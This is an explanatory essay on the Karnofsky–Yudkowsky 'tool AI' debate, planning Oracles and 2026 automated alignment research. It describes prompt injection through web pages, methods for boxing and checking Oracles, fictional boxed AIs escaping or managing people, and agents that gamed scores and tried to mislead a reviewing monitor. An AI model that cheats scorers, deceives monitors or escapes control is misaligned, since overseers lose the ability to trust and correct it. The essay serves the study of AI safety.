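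Few users accepted everything without comment. They corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Even so, Baumann and colleagues found with an automatic scanner that the code that agents wrote almost alone introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. Users kept 65% of what the agent wrote when it worked almost alone, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The code may have suited the task better, or users may have checked it less.

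Requiring users to approve every action would not necessarily have caught the weaknesses. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argued in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. He preferred Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks some actions without consulting the user, though he noted that it would not have stopped the action in 11% of the cases in one test.

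Willison worried more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. A planner that only prints its plans can be tricked the same way, but its user would at least see a strange recommendation, such as emailing the company's passwords to an unknown address. An outer loop that doesn't require approval would send the email automatically.

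## Whether a planning Oracle would make earlier safety theory unnecessary

Karnofsky thought that most theory about the safety of AGI written long before anyone could build one would probably be wasted. In the emails that he and Tallinn published, he wrote on 15 June 2011 that by the time anybody needed knowledge developed for the very distant future, someone would probably have built a much more efficient way to produce it, such as a narrow AI (a system skilled in one field). He had told Tallinn by phone that designing safety tools now was a bit like designing Facebook before the Internet. By "distant" he meant how much technology would come first, not how many years. He didn't find it unreasonable to put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more, but he expected many revolutionary narrow AIs before it.

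He saw two ways the Institute's work could become "moot". A team with a planning Oracle or strong narrow AI might study the Institute's questions and soon work out everything the Institute had found and far more. Or the team might develop superweapons, take control of the world's resources and stop all other AI projects. The theory would then be useless, but people wouldn't necessarily be safe.

Karnofsky imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level, and an AI with expertise in the social sciences that might show that Friendliness theory would have almost no effect on whoever eventually built AGI. Tallinn agreed that such tools were possible but wanted a plausible account of who would build them and use them this way. The narrow-AI developers he had spoken to were usually unaware of the safety problem. He put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster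 in double digits and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, for whom working on a cure too early is much better than doing nothing.

Even if a planning Oracle could redo years of safety theory in a week, this would help only if someone asked it to before the theory was needed. That is less certain if, as Karnofsky expected, the Oracle's owner asks first for medical advances or superweapons.

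### Skills that both designs need

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that the Institute's skills would be useless for a planning Oracle, which he noticed Tallinn had not done. He compared this to thinking that a specialist who uses machine learning to increase sales of oranges couldn't do the same for bananas. Although a planner and an agent look different from outside, both have to predict the world and find the user inside a model of the world that the machine built for itself, so he would have hired almost the same team for either.

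The skill he had in mind was reading mathematics and seeing what a machine that followed it would do. AIXI's equation, for example, treats the machine as separate from its environment, so nothing in it represents the machine as a physical object that can break. Yudkowsky remarked that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head. Nobody would guess this from a description of AIXI as an ideal agent, and the English description of a planning Oracle could hide similar faults.

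This is a good reason to train such people, but it is a weaker defence of what they had already written. Tallinn cited, as an example of a tool the Institute was developing, a decision theory for systems that can rewrite their own source code. A planner with fixed code would hardly need that theory. A donor who expected planning Oracles could reasonably have valued the Institute's researchers while doubting that some of their papers would ever be useful.

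Yudkowsky responded separately to the idea of a philosopher AI. Anyone who had one could ask it "What AI should we build?", so he thought building it must be as hard as the whole problem of Friendly AI. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they understood exactly what work it was doing to win. Nobody has a similar understanding of what a program would have to do to answer a hard philosophical question correctly. He didn't call such a machine impossible, since human philosophers make progress. A commenter's summary, which Yudkowsky approved, adds that people would still need a way to know whether the program's answers were correct.

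People would only need to recognise the answer, not know it beforehand. If the missing piece of theory is a theorem, a machine could supply a checkable proof, and Karnofsky would be right that years of human effort had been unnecessary. But people would still have to decide which theorem is worth proving, so the early work most likely to stay useful is work that helps them recognise a good answer.

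### Tallinn's conjunction

Tallinn's summary of 24 June 2011, which credited Karnofsky with at least 99% confidence, joined three conditions:

- (A) The first AGI would be a planning Oracle.
- (B) It would have no side effects, such as taking over extra resources or giving manipulative answers.
- (C) Nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI.

The probability of all three is

$$\Pr(A, B, C) = \Pr(A)\cdot\Pr(B \mid A)\cdot\Pr(C \mid A, B)$$

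where the second factor is the chance of B if A is true, and the third is the chance of C if both A and B are. If the three factors are equal, each must be the cube root of the total:

| Each factor | All three together |
|---|---|
| 0.9967 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.22 | 0.01 |

To be 99% sure of the whole, Karnofsky would have needed to be more than 99.6% sure of each part, which is far too confident for forecasts about a machine nobody had built. Someone who is 90% sure of each part should be only 73% sure of the whole.

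The table also weakens Tallinn's argument. He based the higher of his two estimates, under 10%, on the number of conditions alone ("too many ANDs"). But three conditions bring the total below 10% only if they are, on average, less likely than not. The conditions also tend to occur together, because developers careful enough to build a pure planner are more likely than others to check it for side effects and less likely to use it to build an agent. Tallinn did have reasons to doubt each condition, but his low figure depends on those reasons rather than on the number of conditions.

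Karnofsky only partly accepted the summary, saying that it captured his main intuitions and might be close enough for now. He added that anyone can restate a prediction as a long list of things that must all be true. He thought the scenario in which the Institute's work mattered was the one with too many conditions. AGI would have to arrive before the theory had been redone with better tools, it would have to improve itself and act on its own, and its builders would have to use the theory. If each of these four conditions has a 70% chance, multiplying them gives only a 24% chance that all four hold.

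He could also think the work was probably useless without being 99% confident in planning Oracles, because he thought narrow AI would most likely make it obsolete first. Suppose he gave that an 80% chance, and gave Tallinn's three conditions a 73% chance in the remaining cases. The chance that the work was useless would then be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.73, or about 95%. Tallinn could have accepted this figure and still supported the Institute, since a 5% chance of helping to prevent human extinction may be worth a lot of money. Karnofsky recognised that they disagreed about how to act on low probabilities.

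Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Each treated his own expectation as the default and asked the other to establish every step of an alternative. Tallinn thought that human intelligence had obviously transformed the planet, and that anyone who said the Institute's work couldn't be useful therefore had to show why. Karnofsky expected AGI to resemble earlier software by default, and wanted others to explain why it would inherently work differently.

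Two days before his summary, Tallinn had also listed the condition that no significant part of the Institute's current work would apply to a planning Oracle, but he left it out of the summary. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true if the other conditions were. Yudkowsky's orange-and-banana argument is against this condition. If he was right, even complete certainty about the other three wouldn't show that the work was wasted.

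### Testing and proving

Karnofsky thought his routine of building, inspecting and adjusting a planner would be faster than proving a design safe before running it. He also thought it would be safer, because developers would be less likely to put the program to use before they knew how it behaved. He asked the Institute for detailed examples of existing algorithms that people couldn't have developed this way.

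A commenter said that developers of some software tend not to run the whole program until they have put a lot of work into the parts, and gave as examples message encryption software and the navigation software of NASA's space shuttle. Developers of such software do run small pieces of it in isolation. Trying out an encryption program is a poor test, since a message looks just as scrambled when the encryption is weak. At the time, people were criticising Cryptocat, an encrypted chat program, for not clearly warning users that cryptographers hadn't properly vetted it.

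Another commenter pointed out that an encryption scheme can still fail after a hundred researchers have checked the proof, because the proof describes an idealised computer. A real one rounds numbers, may have a poor source of randomness, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes time to work. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. A proof that it accepts only the correct password doesn't cover how long it takes to refuse a wrong one. An attacker who measures the delay learns how many letters at the start are right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

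Karnofsky used cryptography to argue that nobody should trust a proof about an all-powerful agent. The comparison seems to support both proof and testing, since cryptographers prove what they can and invite others to attack the result. Yudkowsky thought most of the safety came from choosing the right thing to prove, which he considered difficult but finite. He wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

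Whether Karnofsky's method works also depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. Developers can learn from a failed test only if they notice the failure and can still fix it. They can still fix a planner that has printed a bad plan, which is a real advantage over an agent, but they may not notice that the plan is bad.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the history of ordinary software had much bearing on AGI. He thought a programmer who kept extending a route planner to plan more things would never arrive at AI, because ordinary programmers write a program to fit a particular problem, while AI researchers have to work out how thinking can solve problems in general. He was right that AI wouldn't grow out of map software. But the companies that train language models build, test and adjust them, much as Karnofsky expected, and none has proved that its model is safe.

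More generally, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", his term for arguments in which each side picks a favourite comparison and treats the matter as settled. The economist Robin Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips. Yudkowsky's oldest example was Socrates' argument that, since opposites come from each other, as waking comes from sleep, the living must come from the dead and souls must survive death. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with Bostrom, in which they supposed that somebody had built a particular design and tried to work out what it would do.

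A commenter replied that this was a way to win the argument by classifying AI without admitting it, because it puts AI among the things that people should reason about in detail while ignoring how similar things have turned out. Yudkowsky had also used comparisons himself, including one to the Netflix Prize. Karnofsky accepted that AGI might need a very different approach from normal software, but he still didn't know which differences would make testing fail. A comparison becomes useful when somebody names the shared feature, which for encryption is that a serious fault may not show when people try the program out.

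### Automated alignment research

Developers can now test part of Karnofsky's forecast, because in 2026 AI agents began to do some alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, reported an agent that reduced several kinds of unsafe behaviour in language models with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help to align themselves. Its agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that they outperformed human researchers.

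Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. It then shared the result with the other copies and started again.

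The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 100% (30 of 40 percentage points). Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results (for three tests, the cube root of their product). Results of 75%, 75% and 0% give a score of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

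For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost about $128 in model fees, not counting the computers that trained the small models, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for a full eight hours. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

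But the conditions favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas, as well as more time and resources to develop them.

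Karnofsky was right that AI would speed up some safety research, at least where a computer can score the answer. But the agents in the experiment relied heavily on earlier research, so the result doesn't suggest that this research was wasted. For flattery, 98% of their methods built on a technique that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier work, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this is weak evidence because there was only one run per condition. Giving an agent one of the human ideas as a starting point made no difference, but the agents without one had read the same literature. People had also written the public tests, which defined what counted as deception or flattery.

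Chen and colleagues also published the study on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the paper, which has a more cautious title, they say only that tests specified in advance decide this. The paper's wording is better because fallible people choose the tests.

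A monitoring program caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be caught less often.

### Problems without a reliable score

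Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that people can already measure. If nobody has a test for a fault, perhaps because it was too minor to notice in weaker models, an agent has no score to improve. In other fields, too, agents can struggle when the problem is more open. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of searching a telecom company's support tickets, reports that research agents often needed human "babysitting", even though people had supplied the data, the code and the method of evaluation.

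*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute three months before Chen and colleagues' study, makes the main argument against relying on such agents for the harder parts of alignment. It considers agents that are not trying to sabotage anything. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, an important example being deciding whether a large body of evidence shows that the next AI system is safe.

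Suppose that ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. Someone who wrongly treats the errors as independent will therefore be far too confident, even if each test report is accurate about its own result. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of different AI agents to be more alike than those of different people, because the agents have the same training and often the same network.

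They also expect such mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

Science usually recovers from errors of judgement. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but physicists dropped the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get this chance, because people who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Karnofsky's routine of building, inspecting and adjusting has the same weakness.

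None of the ten faults resembles the questions the Institute was studying in 2011, such as how a system could trust a successor that reasons as it does. Researchers could test Karnofsky's claim directly by giving one of those questions to agents that had not been trained on the Institute's papers and could not look them up, then measuring how quickly they produced an answer at least as good as the Institute's.

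## Whether researchers would have arrived at the design unprompted

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky also said that one of the things that bothered him most was that the Singularity Institute had published practically nothing about tools, or about why AGI would probably work only as an agent. Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that Karnofsky's suggestion might be right, but that it wasn't obvious enough for the institute's silence to count as negligence.

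### The argument about obviousness

Karnofsky's complaint rests on three premises:

1. A program that shows people plans is a strong alternative to the agent the Institute feared.
2. A group that asks donors for money to deal with a danger should answer the strong alternatives in print.
3. The Institute had published almost nothing about this one.

If all three are true, the Institute neglected something important. Yudkowsky replied with an argument of his own:

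1. If the design were so obvious that leaving it out showed neglect, many able people who had thought about advanced AI would have come up with it independently.
2. They didn't.

Leaving out the planning Oracle therefore didn't show neglect. As Yudkowsky himself said, this doesn't show whether such an Oracle would be safe. He pointed out that he had never told Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook, that he would distrust the whole book for leaving out Yudkowsky's own proposal about self-modification.

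How much the second premise proves depends on what the able people were thinking about. Suppose an idea is so obvious that any expert who considers the problem has an even chance of proposing it. If ten experts consider the problem independently, the chance that none proposes it is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, so their silence would be strong evidence that the idea wasn't obvious. But if only two of the ten asked what to do about a machine smarter than people, the chance is one in four, and their silence is weak evidence. It is weaker still if they had the idea but didn't publish it.

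Yudkowsky named John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good, Norvig, Vernor Vinge and Isaac Asimov as people who had not seen the design as the obvious solution, but he quoted none of them. The Institute had some of the material for a proper count, since Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, had posted a timeline of early ideas about AI risk six weeks before Karnofsky's critique appeared.

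### What the witnesses had proposed

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described a program called the advice taker in his 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program is given statements about where the man, his car and the airport are, and deduces that he should walk to the car and drive. When the program deduces an instruction, it carries it out. In the notation used for Karnofsky's program, this is an `execute` line where McCarthy could have chosen `report`. He wasn't discussing the danger of superhuman machines, though, so he had no particular reason to prefer the safer line.

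In McCarthy's program, the person advises the machine. Yudkowsky mentions a similar arrangement in theorem proving, where people sometimes act as oracles for the software by suggesting a route to a proof, which the program then follows.

Minsky did think about the danger. Norvig and Stuart Russell's textbook credits him with suggesting that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Tallinn later raised the same worry about computronium. The program in Minsky's example only has to answer a question, so he evidently didn't think that asking for an answer made a machine safe. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, he warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents. A planning Oracle also lets the machine choose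 the means, but a person can look at the choice before acting on it. Minsky didn't develop that option in the afterword.

Good's work gives Yudkowsky weaker support. In his 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, Good argued that the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is close to a planning Oracle. But Good hoped the machine would be docile and didn't say how to make it so. A docile machine also has a will but doesn't use it against its owners, whereas Karnofsky wanted a program with no will. Good also expected his machine to design better machines, setting off what he called an intelligence explosion.

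Vinge considered a machine that could only give advice and rejected it. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely think of helpful advice that would also happen to set them free. Vinge saw more promise in amplifying human intelligence. Several years before advanced chess existed, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Amplification keeps a person in charge, as Karnofsky wanted, but it makes that person smarter instead of relying on a separate superhuman planner.

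The design wasn't Vinge's solution, but he had thought of something close to it and published a reason against it. A donor could fairly expect the Institute to discuss an option that a well-known writer had already examined, even if the Institute agreed with his objection.

Asimov wrote about machines of this kind for decades. His robots act for themselves under the Three Laws of Robotics, but Multivac, the giant computer in many of his stories, mainly answers questions. In *The Last Question* (1956), people and their descendants ask it and its successors how to reverse the running down of the universe, and the machines keep replying that they don't have enough data. In *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), Multivac forecasts crimes so that officials can prevent them, but it grows tired of the work and uses its answers to seek its own death, giving a boy instructions that would destroy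 it.

*The Evitable Conflict* (1950) comes closer still to Karnofsky's design. Four great Machines plan the world's economy, and people carry out the plans. When some opponents of the Machines disobey, the Machines allow for this in later plans and quietly arrange for those opponents to lose their influence. Asimov presents this as a fairly happy ending, because the Machines obey the First Law and act for the good of humanity. So more than sixty years before the dispute, he had imagined superhuman planners with people carrying out their plans, and had seen that such a planner might manage the people who read its plans.

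Yudkowsky's best evidence is probably Russell and Norvig's textbook, which organises the whole subject around agents. Its simplest problem-solving agent sets itself a goal, searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it, and then executes the sequence. The main example is finding a route across Romania to Bucharest. The book clearly separates searching from executing, and any student could see that a program might stop after the search and print the route. According to Yudkowsky, the book also has three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI, but doesn't recommend this design as the answer. Russell and Norvig knew every part of the idea and were considering the right problem, so their silence is stronger evidence than McCarthy's.

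Eric Drexler is a partial exception. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he distinguished AI with human social skills from "technical AI", which would do engineering. A machine that designs engines needn't resemble a person, and a design is a kind of plan. But Drexler also gives Yudkowsky some support in his 2019 report on AI services, where he observes that studies of superintelligence had typically treated AI as the mind of a rational agent pursuing some utility, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. If that was still typical seven years after the dispute, Karnofsky's alternative can't have been the first design that occurred to people in the field.

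### Rival answers that seemed obvious

Yudkowsky also lists people who favored other solutions. In his account, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, thought the obvious solution was to merge people with machines, while Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, thought it was to build AI that values a certain mathematically defined kind of complexity in what it perceives. Yudkowsky adds that Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had all written that the Institute was silly to pursue Friendly AI when the solution was plainly something different. Goertzel, an AGI developer, proposed in 2012 that people might build a global "AI nanny" to hold back more dangerous AI until they understood it better. In *Beyond AI* (2007), Hall placed his hopes in machines with a conscience.

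Hibbard's case shows how confident people making such proposals could be. In 2001 he suggested building machines that recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and have it as their goal. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Yudkowsky reports in *Magical Categories* that Hibbard was indignant. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could make it recognise happiness more accurately than any person, so tiny pictures wouldn't fool it.

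Hibbard was defending the machine's ability to recognize what it saw, but Yudkowsky was questioning its goal. A machine could know that a microscopic face wasn't a person and still make trillions of such faces if they satisfied the rule its builders had written.

These rival proposals do show that there was no agreement on a solution. But Yudkowsky didn't stress that most of them answer the question of what goals an acting machine should have. Somebody who starts from that question won't arrive at a machine that doesn't act. Karnofsky could say this was exactly his complaint, that everybody had taken the agent for granted without explaining why.

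A count of published proposals may also be incomplete. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a June 2006 email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky said that any number of AI researchers had made mistakes similar to Hibbard's, and that he had singled out Hibbard for criticism because Hibbard had published his. By this account, the literature contained only some of what researchers believed, so it might easily omit a solution that people thought too simple to be worth a paper.

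Yudkowsky's last group was people trying to build AGI in 2012. He named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Moshe Looks of Google and Henry Markram of the Blue Brain project, and said that none of them considered tool AI the obvious answer. A commenter replied, without giving a source, that Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins both thought tool AI the most likely approach.

The claim is believable for Hawkins. His book *On Intelligence* (2004) describes the neocortex as a system that remembers patterns and predicts what comes next, and he expected intelligent machines not to have human desires unless somebody deliberately added them. Another commenter drew the same conclusion from the book, expecting that people would feed such a machine data and could choose whether to use its predictions. But such a machine would make predictions, not search for plans. The claim is harder to support for Ng, whose best-known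 early work included teaching model helicopters to fly themselves.

### Oracles before 2012

The clearest evidence against Yudkowsky's second premise is in his own earlier writing. *Dreams of Friendliness*, his 2008 post about Oracles, begins by saying that "every now and then" somebody proposes one. It then describes how the conversation usually runs when someone "reinvents" the idea, which means that people were coming up with it independently.

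In Yudkowsky's version of the conversation, the other person first suggests that a machine that only answers questions wouldn't need to be Friendly or have any goals. When that doesn't persuade him, they suggest locking the machine in a box. He answers that it could talk its way out. They then propose giving it the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any other effect.

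Yudkowsky thought this last suggestion silly, but he had really heard it. A working computer moves electrons and spins a hard drive, and these have tiny gravitational effects outside the room. The trouble with the infinite penalty is easy to see in the mathematics. If an action has any probability $\varepsilon > 0$ of causing a forbidden effect, and otherwise earns some finite utility $u$, its expected utility is

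$$(1-\varepsilon)\,u + \varepsilon\,(-\infty) = -\infty$$

This holds however small $\varepsilon$ is. Every action the machine could take, including doing nothing, gets the same score, so the rule gives it no way to choose between them. A large finite penalty would avoid this, but the designers would then have to say which effects are large enough to count.

Yudkowsky claimed that making an Oracle behave as its programmers meant is a substantial Friendly AI problem, hidden in the second step of a proposal that seems to avoid it. He didn't claim that nobody could build one. He also took the idea seriously because Bostrom thought that Oracles might be important. He wrote in the comments that he didn't disagree with Bostrom lightly, so every year or so he reconsidered the idea and asked how much safety it would provide.

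*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the Oxford paper, likewise calls the Oracle an "often proposed" solution and gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common name for it.

Two readers of the 2008 post went further than the usual proposal. One was Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later. He described a system that takes in data and maintains one huge probability distribution, which people could use to look up the probability of a future event given some other event. Nothing in the system would make it try to gather information or develop goals, and he compared it to a very fancy version of the file compression program GZIP. (A program that predicts data well can also compress it well.) Legg thought the danger was that people might notice the forecasts would improve if the system collected its own data, and then modify it to do so.

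Yudkowsky didn't call this impossible, but he asked what would happen if somebody wanted to know what a typical unfriendly AI would do. The machine might have to run a copy of that AI inside its model of the world to forecast its behaviour, and the copy might find a way to influence the people reading the results. He was "extremely doubtful" that any superintelligence could be safe just by being passive. Another commenter argued that building an accurate model is itself a goal, and that getting more computing power would serve it. Legg answered that his program would take some data, update its probabilities and halt.

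The other reader, apparently the software developer Denis Bider, told Yudkowsky that his proposal was "not a superintelligence, it's a tool", four years before Karnofsky used the word "tool". It would keep the part of intelligence that can search through vast amounts of data and leave out the part that has motives. He compared it to Google with better algorithms. People would use the tool to improve it, and he couldn't see why anybody would want to exclude themselves from that process by letting the machine improve itself.

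Karnofsky said of these comments in his critique that Bider and Legg seemed to be picturing something similar to his own idea, but that the discussion had ended without settling anything. When Less Wrong reposted *Dreams of Friendliness* in August 2012, one reader thought the post and the exchange with Legg already covered most of what Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had been arguing about.

### How narrowly to define the design

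Whether Yudkowsky's second premise is true depends on which features an earlier proposal must share with Karnofsky's:

| Proposal | Do people do the acting? | Does it find plans? | Is it free of aims? | Is its code fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's docile machine | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | It designs better machines |
| Asimov's Multivac | Mostly | Sometimes | No | No, it adjusts itself |
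| Legg's passive system | Yes | No, it forecasts | Yes | Yes, unless people change it |
| Bider's tool | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, people improve it |
| Karnofsky's planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the first column is enough to count as the design, the idea was old and common. Requiring the third as well doesn't make it rare, because according to Yudkowsky, people who reinvented the Oracle most often began by saying that a question-answering machine wouldn't need goals. Proposals for the complete combination in a machine that plans better than people on any subject seem to have been rare. Bider came closest, but he said that he wasn't describing a superintelligence.

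This creates a difficulty for both men. If Karnofsky's design is just an Oracle, many people had thought of it, but the Institute had not ignored it, since its best-known writer had published a post about it four years earlier. If the design is new, the Institute had said nothing about it, but almost no one else had either. Karnofsky generally took the second view and insisted that his tool was not an Oracle, which made his idea more original but weakened his charge of neglect.

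Karnofsky's more modest charge, that the Institute had never clearly answered the tool objection in writing, is better supported. The Institute's only answer to the general idea was the 2008 passage that he had found too vague, and even Muehlhauser agreed with the charge.

### Strength and frequency

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky's argument in a comment summarising the debate. He agreed that nobody could expect the Institute to answer every criticism of its plans, but thought it reasonable to expect it to anticipate and answer the stronger ones. He therefore thought the dispute depended on how strong one finds the case for tool AI.

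He seems right that strength matters more than frequency. Suppose surgeons recommend a dangerous operation and the patient's sister asks why they don't try tablets first. They owe her an answer even if no doctor has ever suggested tablets, because the case for the operation depends on there being no safer treatment. The Institute's case similarly depended on AGI being an agent. Karnofsky had asked for the reasons to expect that, and the Institute should be able to defend its main assumption however few people have proposed an alternative.

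This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the two men also disagreed about how strong the case was. Yudkowsky thought the proposal sounded strong only in English and lost most of its appeal once someone tried to write down the mathematics. If he was right, it was one weak suggestion among dozens, and he had no special duty to discuss it before the others. The obviousness argument therefore depends on the technical one, although Yudkowsky presented it as something people could check independently.

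A reader answered Karnofsky differently, saying that Karnofsky was, as far as the reader could tell, the first person to distinguish a tool from an Oracle. The reader thought it unreasonable to expect the Institute to anticipate an argument that none of its other critics had thought of.

That isn't a good defence, because the Institute didn't have to invent the objection, which had been public for nearly ten months by May 2012. Karnofsky and Tallinn had published their correspondence, including the program, in 2011, and readers of Less Wrong were discussing it by 21 July that year. Tallinn was one of the Institute's major donors.

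### What closer analysis did to the idea

If a design is natural but easy to overlook, people who study the problem for years should end up closer to it. Some researchers did move closer, but rarely to the version Karnofsky described.

The Oxford researchers studied Oracles in more detail than anyone before them. The paper on risks and mitigation strategies concludes that an Oracle isn't particularly safe but is "strictly safer" than an AI that acts. One argument for this is that a safe Oracle is easier to specify. Libertarians, communists, environmentalists and neo-Nazis would give an AI that acts different values, but they would all describe a safe Oracle as a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately.

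The argument is weaker than it seems. Hitler and Gandhi could also have agreed on wanting a machine that obeys its owner's commands, but that wouldn't have made it safe or easy to program. Their differences would also return as soon as the machine made plans, because they would ask for very different ones. The argument is better evidence that an Oracle's builders could work together than that everyone else would be safe from its users.

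The paper then describes ways to control an Oracle. Its keepers can bury it in a bunker, restrict it to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and reset it after each question so that it can't carry out a long scheme. They can also put the same question to several different Oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie works only if all of them happen to tell the same one.

Another method is to check a random sample of answers. The keepers ask only questions that people could eventually solve, and they choose which answers to check after the machine has given them, so it can't behave well only when it expects a check. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all turn out to be right, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The test is useful and takes few resources, but it doesn't show whether the machine is right about questions that people can't solve, which are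 the main reason to build a superhuman planner.

All these precautions are meant for a machine that might want to escape. Karnofsky had tried to distinguish his own design from such a machine. The paper even remarks that anyone who completely solved the problem of an Oracle's motives would have a Friendly AI. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a longer paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, is a little more guarded and says that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous.

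Bostrom gave tools their own section in *Superintelligence* (2014), beside oracles, "genies" that carry out commands, and "sovereigns" that act freely. He found an Oracle attractive because people could both confine it and choose its goals with care, but he worried that it would give enormous power to whoever asked the questions. His argument about powerful search led him to think that a tool with no goals might be less safe than an agent built on purpose. Within about two years, then, Bostrom had felt obliged to answer Karnofsky's objection in the standard book on the subject. Although he rejected the objection, this is decent evidence that it had deserved an answer in 2012.

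Karnofsky also wrote, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he led, made them one of its priorities, and in the same year it gave money to MIRI, which he had once advised donors not to support. These changes show that he no longer thought ordinary software development would probably take care of the danger, though they don't show that he had been wrong about tools.

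By 2022 he was explaining to general readers how an AI trained by trial and error might acquire aims that nobody intended. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, from December of that year, lists "limited AI", meaning systems that are narrow in what they do or don't look far ahead, as one of three reasons to think that people might avoid disaster. In 2011 he had expected this safer kind of AI by default. Now he only hoped for it, and he was concerned that people might prefer less limited systems because they can do more.

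Others moved towards tools during the same period. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor without goals, and Drexler's services divide up the work that a single agent might do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, has advocated tools most directly. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and two others. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that companies should stop short of AGI and build "Tool AI". Tegmark makes much the same case, and wants developers to show that they can control a powerful system before they may sell it, as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe.

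They use Karnofsky's word "tool" but not his definition. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he would allow many that lack one of these traits. A self-driving car can be a tool in this sense because it does only one job, although Karnofsky would have called it an agent. A planning Oracle would be as general and intelligent as its builders could make it. It would lack only autonomy, which a short outer loop could add, so it is closer to what Aguirre fears than most of the tools he recommends.

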